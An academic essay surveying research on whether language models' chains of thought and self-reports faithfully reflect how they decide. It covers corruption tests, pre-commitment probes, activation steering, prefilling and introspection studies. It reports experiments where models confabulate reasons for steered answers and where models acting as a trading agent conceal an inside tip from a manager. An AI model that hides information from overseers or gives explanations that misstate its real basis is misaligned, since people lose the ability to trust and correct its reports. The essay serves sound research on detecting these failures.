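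This objection is especially pressing for a neural network because it processes text in layers, and if an experimenter holds the later layers fixed, no fact in the prompt can affect the answer. A better requirement than directness may be that the steps between the reason and the decision preserve the reason's content. When a cracked base makes it seem that the lamp is damaged, that impression is still about the lamp, whereas a thought about butterflies or a line count is not.

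In the case of the line-counting assistant, the number of lines plays the part of the butterfly thought. If we replace the line about the crack with one about the weather, the number stays at six and the assistant still approves. So the crack is not a direct cause, provided that we treat the number of lines as a separate variable. McCain tells us to include anything that could plausibly influence the belief. But he also holds that a strange detour through the brain, between the states that make up a reason and a belief, doesn't stop the belief from resting on the reason. Someone could dismiss the number of lines as a detail of such a detour.

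Suppose we do dismiss it, and consider an assistant that approves after any list of *two* or more lines. Its list for this customer has only two lines, one about the crack and one about the 12 days. It refuses if we delete either line, and there are no other lines to remove. It therefore meets all three conditions, though it would also have approved after a list that said "The base is intact" and "The lamp arrived 90 days ago".

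This test is limited because it treats each reason as either present or absent. McCain uses two values for simplicity but allows finer ones. If the line about the base can read "cracked", read "intact" or be missing, we can see that removing it changes the decision but reversing it does not. To rule out deviant formation, we therefore have to show both that the reason caused the decision and that the decision follows the reason's content.

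### Separating content from length, wording and position

Editing a text almost always changes several things at once. Deleting the line about the crack removes a fact, shortens the list, and moves the later lines up. If the assistant then refuses, it may be responding to any of these changes.

The remedy is to make edits in pairs. One edit changes "cracked" to "intact", which reverses the meaning but leaves the line's length and position almost unchanged. The other keeps every fact but joins two lines into one or reorders the list. An assistant that decides on the facts should respond to the first edit and ignore the second, while the line-counting assistant may do the reverse.

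It also matters which edits change the decision. Suppose an assistant refuses when we change 12 days to 45, but also when we change it to 25, which is still within the limit. The edits affect its decision, but perhaps only because it refuses whenever the date in its chain doesn't match the one in the order record.

The assistant can read the facts in both the customer's message and its own chain of thought, which complicates the matter further. If we edit only the chain of thought, the message still describes the crack, and an assistant that still approves may be relying on the message. In that case, the decision would be a good one even though the chain of thought had no effect on it.

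Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure part of this without editing each fact by hand. For every step in a chain, they identify the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the question. They call this set the step's semantic support. They then split the information that earlier steps carry about the new one into two amounts:

- supported dependence = I(step; its support | question)
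- further dependence = I(step; other earlier steps | question, its support)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the terms after the bar are taken as known. The unfaithfulness score is the share of further dependence, added up over the chain and the final answer. Higher scores went with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but were only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

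The original line-counting assistant would probably score badly, because its approval depends on the packaging and the photograph even after we account for the crack and the date. But the measure would not detect an assistant that approved whenever the line about the crack was long. That assistant's decision would depend only on a line that supports the refund, so it would count as faithful. The measure shows which steps a decision depends on, but deviant formation also concerns which features of those steps affect the decision.

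### Cutting, filling, rewording and corrupting a chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for most later experiments. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter model trained to be a helpful assistant. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each, and interfered with them in four ways. The model is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still in use.

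*Cutting the chain short.* The researchers stopped each chain after every sentence and asked for an answer. The average share of these answers that differed from the one after the full chain was roughly 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. The chain changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 per cent of the time on the three sets where it changed it least often.

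A changed answer in this test shows that the missing text had an effect, but not that its content was responsible, because cutting a chain of thought short removes both facts and length. The line-counting assistant would appear to reason well on this test, since its answer also changes when it has written only half its list.

One test replaces the chain of thought with filler. Lanham and colleagues used rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question, and found no gain in accuracy over answering immediately. This is evidence against the simplest deviant route, in which a chain helps only by being long. The evidence is limited because a model that rarely saw rows of dots in training may treat them differently from sentences. The line-counting assistant might also count only lines that look like facts, and so ignore the dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that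 filler also failed to help Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common questions, but cautions that this may not hold for larger models.

In the paraphrasing test, a second model reworded the opening of the chain of thought without seeing the question, and the first model continued from there. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the question sets. If the benefit had depended on the particular words, for example through a code that readers can't see, rewording should have removed it. But a paraphrase usually keeps the order of the sentences and much of their length, so this test doesn't show whether the benefit depends on those features.

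Inserting an error comes closest to the edit from "cracked" to "intact". Another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model then wrote the rest of the chain and answered. The same summary number was 0.52 for AQuA and 0.07 for ARC Easy, and the sets ranked in nearly the same order as before.

Lanham and colleagues counted how often the answer changed, but not how often it changed to the answer the mistake implied. In one of their examples, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 per cent. The inserted mistake changes 24 to 20. The model calculates 6 per cent, which isn't among the options, and chooses 4.67 per cent. They describe this as choosing the nearest option, but 7.2 is slightly nearer to 6 than 4.67 is. The mistake affected the calculation, since 20 per cent of 30 per cent is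 6 per cent, but the last step, from 6 to 4.67, doesn't follow from anything in the chain of thought.

They also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, writing a chain of thought changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. When they varied the difficulty of sums, the chain mattered less for easier sums and for larger models. They suggested that a model relies on its chain when it can't do the task without one.

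### Difficult tasks and corrupted steps

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested that suggestion on newer but still fairly small models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, corrupted one step, cut the reasoning off there, and made the model continue. Some errors were wrong numbers or swapped operators, and others were false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

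The model could carry on as if the error weren't there, notice it and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. These are the shares that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (academic knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed hard reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

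Gemma's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent, so errors spread more where it was less accurate. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the share ranged from 7.5 per cent for high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent for global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that a chain is decorative on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones. The DeepSeek model, which was specially trained in reasoning, fits this less well. It was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K, but its errors were rare on both. Jia and Mu attribute this partly to its tendency to check its own steps and partly to how they selected its chains.

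The original comparison used wrong numbers only on GSM8K, so the low rate there might have come from the kind of error rather than the ease of the task. To correct this, the researchers inserted false statements into GSM8K chains, and 6.5 per cent led to wrong answers. When they inserted wrong numbers into chains for a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5 per cent did. In a statistical analysis of 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation explained, and the kind of error for 0.8 per cent.

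The kind of error matters more than those last figures suggest. On the hard arithmetic task, false statements spread in only 18.6 per cent of cases, 46 percentage points below the rate for wrong numbers. On two other tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, wrong numbers spread slightly less often than false statements. Jia and Mu explain that a wrong number corrupts a calculation but is irrelevant to a question about logic.

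This detail matters more for deviant formation than the main result does. If corrupted steps did harm only by being odd or disrupting the text, their relevance to the task shouldn't matter much. Jia and Mu also found that words from the inserted error appeared more often in continuations that went wrong than in those that ignored it. The content of the step therefore seems to have an effect, at least on hard arithmetic.

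It remains unclear how often a corrupted step leads the model to the answer that step implies, since the model may give a different wrong answer. An experimenter could easily check this with arithmetic by working out what the sum would come to with the wrong number in it, then counting how often the model gives exactly that result.

The labels also call for caution. Two people checked a sample of BIG-Bench Hard continuations labelled as following the error, and they agreed with the label in only 60 per cent of cases. Most of the others had reached an acceptable answer in a form that the automatic scoring missed. In a random sample, people put the rate of following the error at 24 per cent for BIG-Bench Hard, 15 per cent for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the trend remains but is less steep. The distinction between ignoring an error and correcting it is much less reliable. The share classed as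 ignoring it ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent, depending on how the researchers worded their instructions to the classifying model.

Errors also spread more often when they came earlier in the chain. Those a quarter of the way through spread in 33.5 per cent of cases, and those three-quarters of the way through in 22.5 per cent, partly because an early error has more later steps to affect. This doesn't make the influence deviant, but an experimenter who compares a reversed fact near the start of a chain with a harmless rewording near the end may mistake the effect of position for the effect of the reversal.

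A low rate is weak evidence of how the decision was formed. When Gemma ignores a corrupted step in a school mathematics problem, it presumably works from the numbers in the question, which are still there. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test measures only whether the chain affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's reasoning correctly.

### Training on reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem

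None of these experiments found a chain of thought that helps regardless of its content. The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025), which trained some models on correct worked solutions and others on corrupted ones, whose steps were unrelated to the problem they were paired with. The models trained on corrupted solutions solved problems about as well as the others, and did better on problems unlike those in training. Even the models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones before reaching a correct answer. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made the answers more accurate without making the steps more valid.

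*Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as thought, describes a similar result for question answering. Models trained on wrong intermediate steps with correct answers did better than those trained on correct steps. The paper also cites work by Li and colleagues in which a smaller model learned mathematics and programming from a larger model's chains of thought, and did about as well when those chains contained errors.

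Training on worked steps gave considerably better results than training on answers alone, so the steps apparently help, though not in the way a reader would expect. The extra text may give the network room for more computation before it has to answer. The steps may also carry information in a form that the network can use but people can't recognise. Or practice in writing long, orderly text may improve the network in some way that has little to do with any particular chain of steps.

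Only the first of these is much like the line-counting assistant, and even that isn't a case of deviant formation, which requires reasons that favour the decision. A chain about a different problem contains none. The results do show that writing a chain can improve a network's performance even when the network doesn't use the chain as an argument. If the chain happened to contain good reasons, they could help in the same way, by adding length.

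An experimenter could take a model trained on *correct* steps and, just before it answers, replace its chain with an equally long one from another problem. If the model still did better than with no chain, the correct steps would have been helping at least partly as filler. Lanham and colleagues ran a crude version of this test by replacing the chain with dots, which didn't help. But their model had not been trained on dots, whereas Valmeekam's models had been trained on irrelevant steps, so the two findings are compatible. Neither shows how an ordinary model uses a chain that makes sense.

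### Reading the answer before the chain begins

A chain may also have little effect because the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the chain. In *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a 2026 workshop paper with the same title as the LessWrong post, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso looked for such answers inside five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. In four tasks with two possible answers each, the models had to judge whether a statement about history contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a behaviour was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

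Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the network's activations at the colon, before the model had written anything. They sorted 500 training examples by the answer that the model went on to give, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. For a new question with activations x, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

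score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

A high score predicts "yes". This difference-of-means probe is about as simple as a probe can be, so it is unlikely to have computed the answers itself. The researchers also shuffled which answer appeared as option A and trained the probe on the answer's meaning, so it couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

The probe's success was measured by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Every model's AUC was above 0.98 for anachronisms and social judgements. The range was 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for Logical Deduction, the task about premises and conclusions.

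Writing a chain also helped most on this task. The larger Gemma model got 65.4 per cent of the logic questions right without a chain and 89.6 per cent with one, while its accuracy on anachronisms rose only from 87.4 to 87.8 per cent. When the model needs to write a chain to solve a problem, it has less of an answer that can be read before it starts writing.

A probe can pick up something that the network itself never uses, so the researchers intervened as well. While the model wrote its chain and its answer, they added a multiple of w to its activations at every step:

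new x = x + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The baseline was a random vector of the same length, added at right angles to w. It is needed because any large disturbance can leave a model guessing between the two answers, which would change its answer about half the time. The random pushes did level off at about that rate. Pushing along w changed more answers than the random pushes did in every combination of model and task, and the gap was widest for the two largest models, which the random pushes disturbed least.

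In one example, a model correctly rejected as implausible a sentence in which Lionel Messi shoots a free throw. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. They call this confabulation, since the model supplies a false premise from which the wrong answer follows. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. A third group had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and these cases became more common as the push became stronger.

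Cox and colleagues use the second pattern to argue that w affects the answer without going through the chain. If the push worked by changing what the model wrote, the text should have changed to support the new answer. The argument is sound but limited, because the confabulated chains are equally consistent with w working through the chain. Once the model has written that Messi plays basketball, that sentence could lead it to the answer. The researchers also kept pushing while the model was choosing its final word, so some of the effect may have come from that last step. They acknowledge this and propose stopping the push just before the answer as a further test.

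The experiment caused these false premises and stray conclusions, so they show what a model can write when something outside its reasons fixes its answer, not how often models do this without intervention. In a further experiment on one model trained specifically to reason, the probe predicted answers with some success, but pushing along w rarely changed them.

### Removing a chain and replacing it

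In the same study, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers for each combination of model and task and replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20 per cent of the answers changed. Replacing the chain with one containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer changed far more answers, including over half of those about anachronisms for every model, even though the models needed a chain least on that task.

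So a model can have an answer ready, give it without any reasoning, and still change it when the text in its context supports a different one. This makes "pre-committed" a slightly misleading term for the original answer, which is more like a first opinion.

McCain's example of Sally and her wishful thinking illustrates that when two causes each suffice for a belief, removing one leaves the belief in place. Similarly, if the question and the chain of thought are each enough to lead the model to the right answer, deleting the chain won't change the answer, even if the model was using it. The ellipsis test therefore shows only that the model doesn't need its chain. To show that the chain made no contribution, an experimenter would have to weaken the early answer inside the network and then see whether the chain could produce the answer on its own.

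When a question has only two possible answers, a changed answer in the replacement test doesn't show whether the model followed the false chain's argument or was confused by it and guessed, because any change is to the answer the chain recommends. Guessing alone would produce that answer about half the time, so rates only a little above half are weak evidence that the chain's content caused the change. A question with five options would distinguish the two cases much better.

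### Early answers and good reasons

A model that settles on an answer before writing its chain of thought may still have decided for the right reasons, because it has already processed the whole prompt, which usually contains the relevant facts. An early answer therefore isn't enough to show that the decision was improperly made.

Cox and colleagues' interpretation of their probe fits this picture. When they translated w into words from the model's vocabulary, the top results were general concepts relevant to the task, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, so they don't think w means "my answer is A". If the network represents a sentence as impossible because the sentence puts a telephone in ancient Rome, then its early answer is based on the right fact.

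*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. It compares the action that a model chose after reasoning with the one it chose when made to act at once, in simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and tasks that involved calling software tools. As training went on, both kinds of action improved, and the advantage of reasoning first stayed about the same. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different action, versions from later in training were more likely to stick with the action that the prompt suggested.

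The models may have been learning to make better decisions from the information in their prompts, even though they seemed to be learning to ignore their own reasoning. An agent's prompt contains its instructions, everything it has done so far and the results, which is often enough to determine the next step. When somebody swaps in a chain of reasoning that recommends the wrong action, it is sensible for the model to keep relying on the evidence in the prompt.

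In the same study, Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the route from prompt to action as a shortcut. They tried to weaken it by training the model on its reasoning but not on the final action for some of the training examples. The resulting models did better on unfamiliar tasks in most of the combinations tested. This suggests that the ordinary models had partly learned to rely on features of the prompt that were specific to the training tasks, and so weren't good reasons for the action. One such feature might have been a familiar phrase that usually came before a particular move.

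Whether an early answer is deviantly formed therefore depends on what in the prompt produced it, and we can test that with the same method one stage earlier. Suppose a probe predicts the refund assistant's decision before the assistant starts writing. An experimenter could reverse the facts in the customer's message or the order record while keeping the length and layout the same. If the probe's score moves from approval to refusal, the early answer depended on the facts. If the score falls only when the customer's message is shorter, the decision was already deviant before the chain of thought began.

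## Evidence about whether a report is accurate

An experimenter can learn how the refund assistant decides by changing what it reads, without asking it anything. To check the assistant's explanation, the experimenter also needs independent evidence of the real basis for the decision. Asking again is not enough, because the assistant could repeat the same false account. Researchers have addressed this by putting something into a model and then asking about it, or by working out from an experiment's design what could not have been in the model.

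### Preferences put in by training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess. They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and each decision-maker had five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute. He picked whichever option had the higher score:

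score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x is the option's value on an attribute, put on a common scale, and w is that attribute's weight. A negative weight means that more of the attribute makes the option worse.

The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each decision-maker, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how heavily it actually weighed each attribute. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute, with no earlier choices in view from which to infer the answer.

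Since the training didn't take perfectly, the reports have to match the weights in use, not the intended ones. Here is how the comparison works for one decision-maker, with invented numbers:

| Attribute | Weight in use | Weight the trained model reports | Weight the original model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −50 | 30 | 50 |
| Natural light | 40 | 50 | 40 |
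| Quiet | −20 | −30 | 60 |
| Walkability | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The weights in use average 10 and the trained model's reports average 20. Subtracting these averages leaves 60, −60, 30, −30 and 0 for the weights in use, and 20, 10, 30, −50 and −10 for the reports. Multiplying the pairs and adding up gives 3,000. The squares add up to 9,000 and 4,000, so

r = 3,000 / √(9,000 × 4,000) = 0.5

The same sum for the original model is zero. Its reports describe what most people want from a condo, which is unrelated to what Macbeth wants.

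A report can still be seriously wrong when the correlation is 0.5. Suppose one condo scores 0.3 higher than another on floor area and 0.8 higher on ceiling height, and they are otherwise alike. The weights the model actually uses give the first condo an advantage of 70 × 0.3 − 50 × 0.8 = −19, so the model rejects it. The reported weights give it an advantage of 40 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.8 = 36, so anyone relying on the report would expect the model to choose it.

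The correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, they were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they know of for people is about 0.80.

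The training on reports also helped with 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had only their ordinary preferences, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is encouraging because nobody would need to install a preference before asking about it, but it is weaker evidence. A model's ordinary idea of what cereal Jean Valjean would like is presumably close to what anyone would guess, so the model could report it accurately by guessing, which was much harder when the weights were random.

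Reports can also correlate perfectly with the weights in use and still be wrong. If every reported weight were 60 higher than the real one, the correlation would be perfect, but the dislike of high ceilings would be reported as a mild liking for them. The reports also describe how a model weighs things in general. An assistant could know that it usually gives damage a lot of weight and still be wrong about why it approved this refund.

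Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspect. Training on the choices may also have made the models disposed to describe those choices correctly. Perhaps they learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, much as a reader learns a fact about a character, and repeated it when asked. If that stored fact also guides the choices, the report is well connected to them. If the network learned to choose and to describe separately, a little more training could make the report inaccurate without making it sound less convincing.

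### A word the model did not choose

An experimenter can also insert a state into a running model and see whether the model's report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations as it prepared to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector that roughly represents bread. Adding this vector to the model's activations is the same sort of intervention that Cox and colleagues used to push their models towards "yes" or "no".

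In the test most relevant to decisions, Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He wrote a random word into its reply in place of its own answer, a technique called prefilling, and then asked whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The model typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

He then repeated the test, adding the vector for the word to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the word appeared. The model then often accepted "bread" as intended and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model denied intending the word less often when the vector was added to layers slightly past the middle of the network. The vector for an unrelated word produced a smaller drop. Adding the right vector only afterwards, during the question about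 intention, had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop of the models he tested.

So the model's answer depends on something in its earlier state, not just on how odd "bread" looks in the text. This is evidence of a link between a report and an internal state, which conversation alone could not have provided.

But with the vector added, the answer is false, because Lindsey put the word there. Whatever in the model's activations resembled an intention to say "bread" had no part in producing it. Like Larry at the barber's, whose wish for cream soda fitted the trip but didn't cause it, the model had a state that fitted the word but didn't cause it, and it reported that state as the cause. The test therefore suggests that the model checks whether a word *matches* its earlier state, which doesn't establish that the state produced the word. In ordinary use, a state that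 matches the word nearly always did produce it, because nobody is inserting words.

The earlier state may not be an intention, either. Lindsey injected the vector at the sentence, so the model may have processed the sentence as related to bread and judged "bread" a natural response. An onlooker who thought the sentence was about bread would make the same judgement. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that the vector hadn't overwritten the text. He allows that a model might draw on anything between the raw words and a finished plan for its answer.

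Models can recognise an inserted reply by simpler means too. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and Mahajan (2026) prefilled replies that went against a model's consistent preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these replies as foreign, with no false alarms. Flagging depended mainly on a mismatch in style. A mismatch with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer, which models often did without mentioning that anything was wrong. The prompt for the detection experiments in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) explicitly tells the model to look for abrupt changes of style and for phrasing it wouldn't naturally use. A model that succeeds by following this advice has judged the style of the text, which another reader could also do.

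### Noticing that something is odd

Lindsey also told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. He counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

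His standard for introspective awareness has four parts. The model's description of its state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. The state's influence on the description must not pass through the model's own written output, and the model must in some way represent the fact that it is in that state. He acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for the last part.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) has since reproduced the detection result in two large models that anyone can download, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, the Qwen model claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent responses and the Llama model in 31.7 per cent, and neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. Their accuracy at naming the injected concept stayed below 14 per cent at every layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept,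 it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. Detecting that something is unusual is therefore not enough to explain a decision accurately, which requires identifying what influenced it.

Even the claim that Qwen can detect injections needs care. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen also agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Its reports of its own injection were clearly more frequent than its agreement with these control statements at only some layers.

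Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced the original pattern, frequently reported an injected thought here too. Even when they could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, the models couldn't distinguish prompt manipulation from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that noticing an irregularity would produce the same results, but not that the models lack introspection.

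Their objection has less force against the "bread" test, because an unrelated vector is just as irregular and had less effect in that test. A version of their control would still be useful. An experimenter could mention bread in the sentence itself and see whether the model then claims the inserted word as its own. If the model claimed the word as often as it did with the vector, its judgement could rest on how well the word fits the context.

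Detection rates may also understate how much information about an injection the network contains. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's probabilities reflected an injection while its text said there was none. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light further training greatly raised the rates, with detection reaching as much as 95.5 per cent and correct naming 71.2 per cent. Singh and colleagues point out, though, that training may build a mechanism for that one task instead of revealing a general ability.

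### Choices that were never made

A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Some questions later, the user asks which number it chose, and it answers "7". Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that this answer is no evidence that the model had chosen 7, or any other number, when it wrote "DONE". He calls the mistake of treating the answer as such evidence *deferred commitment*.

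With its weights fixed, a standard language model's state depends only on the text so far. The system then picks the next token at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose 100 conversations contain exactly the same text up to the final question. The model was then in the same state at "DONE" in all 100. If it answers "7" in some and "3" in others, the answers can't all be records of a choice in that state, because the state was the same each time.

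This puts a limit on how often such reports can be true. If 30 of the 100 answers are "7" and no other number is more common, then at most 30 are accurate, even on the generous assumption that the shared state somehow held a secret number. In general:

share of accurate reports ≤ share of the most common answer

The state may still have leaned towards 7 in every conversation, but it couldn't have encoded a choice of 7 in one conversation and 3 in another.

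Getting the same answer each time a model is restarted partway through its output wouldn't prove that it chose the answer early. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that a model that always takes the most probable token must reproduce the same ending when restarted along its own path, because nothing in the process is random.

Shkolnikov tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with ten numbered options, measuring the probability of each answer directly. When he only asked the models to choose in secret, their later answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt stated "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they assigned option 8 a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Both models gave the correct value behind the chosen option in all 160 cases when asked for it. When he sampled a choice and left it in the text, later answers matched it about 99 per cent of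 the time.

So the models can keep to a choice once it exists. These successes aren't evidence of introspection, since the choice was written in the text and the models only had to read it. Luo and colleagues found that a model's answers about its secret number changed during a game, and took this to mean that its belief was drifting. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice existed, and almost none when one did.

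Likewise, once a choice was in the text, the models gave reasons for it. If the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason, such as that the option was even-numbered, they gave that reason.

Shkolnikov's software wrote "DONE" and the replies to the intermediate questions, which guaranteed identical text. But in a real conversation, a sampled reply to "Is it even?" would become part of the text and could narrow the later answers. The argument also wouldn't apply to a model that wrote "I'll take 7" in a private chain of thought before replying "DONE".

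It does apply to some refunds. Suppose the assistant writes no chain of thought and, after reading a borderline complaint, gives approval a probability of 70 per cent and refusal 30 per cent. The system then samples approval. The assistant can truthfully say that the crack counted in favour of approval. But if the customer asks why it approved *rather than refused*, nothing in its earlier state explains the difference, because that state was the same in the runs that ended in refusal. An explanation that presents the crack as decisive would be wrong, even if it accurately describes what made approval likely.

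Shkolnikov describes three more mistakes, all about false answers. *Selection misattribution* means assuming that a false answer was the model's most probable one when it was sampled by chance. He showed the models an equipment log and asked counting questions. The usual sampling rules excluded the false answer in most cases. In the rest (123 of 480 for Gemma and 31 for Qwen), about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the true answer was more probable. A single false explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model would usually give it.

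*Utility misattribution* is the assumption that a model favours a falsehood because misleading somebody has an advantage. To test for this, one experiment had models play a trading system that had used an inside tip and was asked about it by a manager. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect varied greatly with wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the questions were framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively. A follow-up on the manager's beliefs was inconclusive. Still, a model that was merely ignorant wouldn't change its answer according to what the listener knows, so such comparisons could help distinguish a lie from a bad guess. The tip was written in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show a model hiding the basis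 of its own decision.

*Emergence misattribution* is the mistake of crediting a model with inventing a deceptive strategy that came from its prompt or training. In an experiment by Shkolnikov, telling Gemma and Qwen exactly how to mislead a manager raised their preference for concealment by about 48 and 24 points respectively, compared with giving them only a goal and a motive. Shkolnikov did not register the experiment in advance, and he says it leaves open where any strategy not stated in the prompt came from.

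### Self-access and informed guessing

If the refund assistant correctly reports that damage counts heavily in its decisions, it may have used information about its own processing, or it may have guessed, as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* seem to have done. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the first possibility the privileged access hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a model interpreting itself can use internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

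The usual test compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on the same evidence about that behaviour. If the first model predicts better, general knowledge and the shared evidence can't fully explain its success.

Results conflict on whether models can predict or explain themselves better than other models can, though three studies suggest they can. In a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, as described by Plunkett and colleagues, trained models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from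 models of other families did.

By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models whether their text was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The models did no better than chance, and they judged their own text no better than other models did.

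A model can have an ordinary advantage in predicting its own behavior. Lindsey describes a finding by Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and no model is more similar to a given model than itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also reports that similarity between two models is associated with better explanations. Alternatively, the model may work out what it would answer and report that. No outsider has quite the same machinery for doing this, but it reveals only what the answer would be, not why.

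A result in which self-reports are no more accurate than outsiders' explanations is also hard to interpret. A clerk may know from the inside that he refunded a lamp because it was cracked, and a colleague watching him may be equally sure of the reason. Their agreement doesn't show that the clerk was guessing. The comparison is most useful where outsiders do badly, so reports about random weights are a better test than reports about damaged lamps.

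Plunkett and colleagues compared their trained models with the original ones, which had no access to the choices. This rules out the possibility that the trained models' reports were just guesses from common sense, but a stricter comparison would give a second model the same 5,000 choices and ask it to estimate the weights. An outsider with enough choices can estimate them rather well, since the researchers' own regression came close to the weights they had set.

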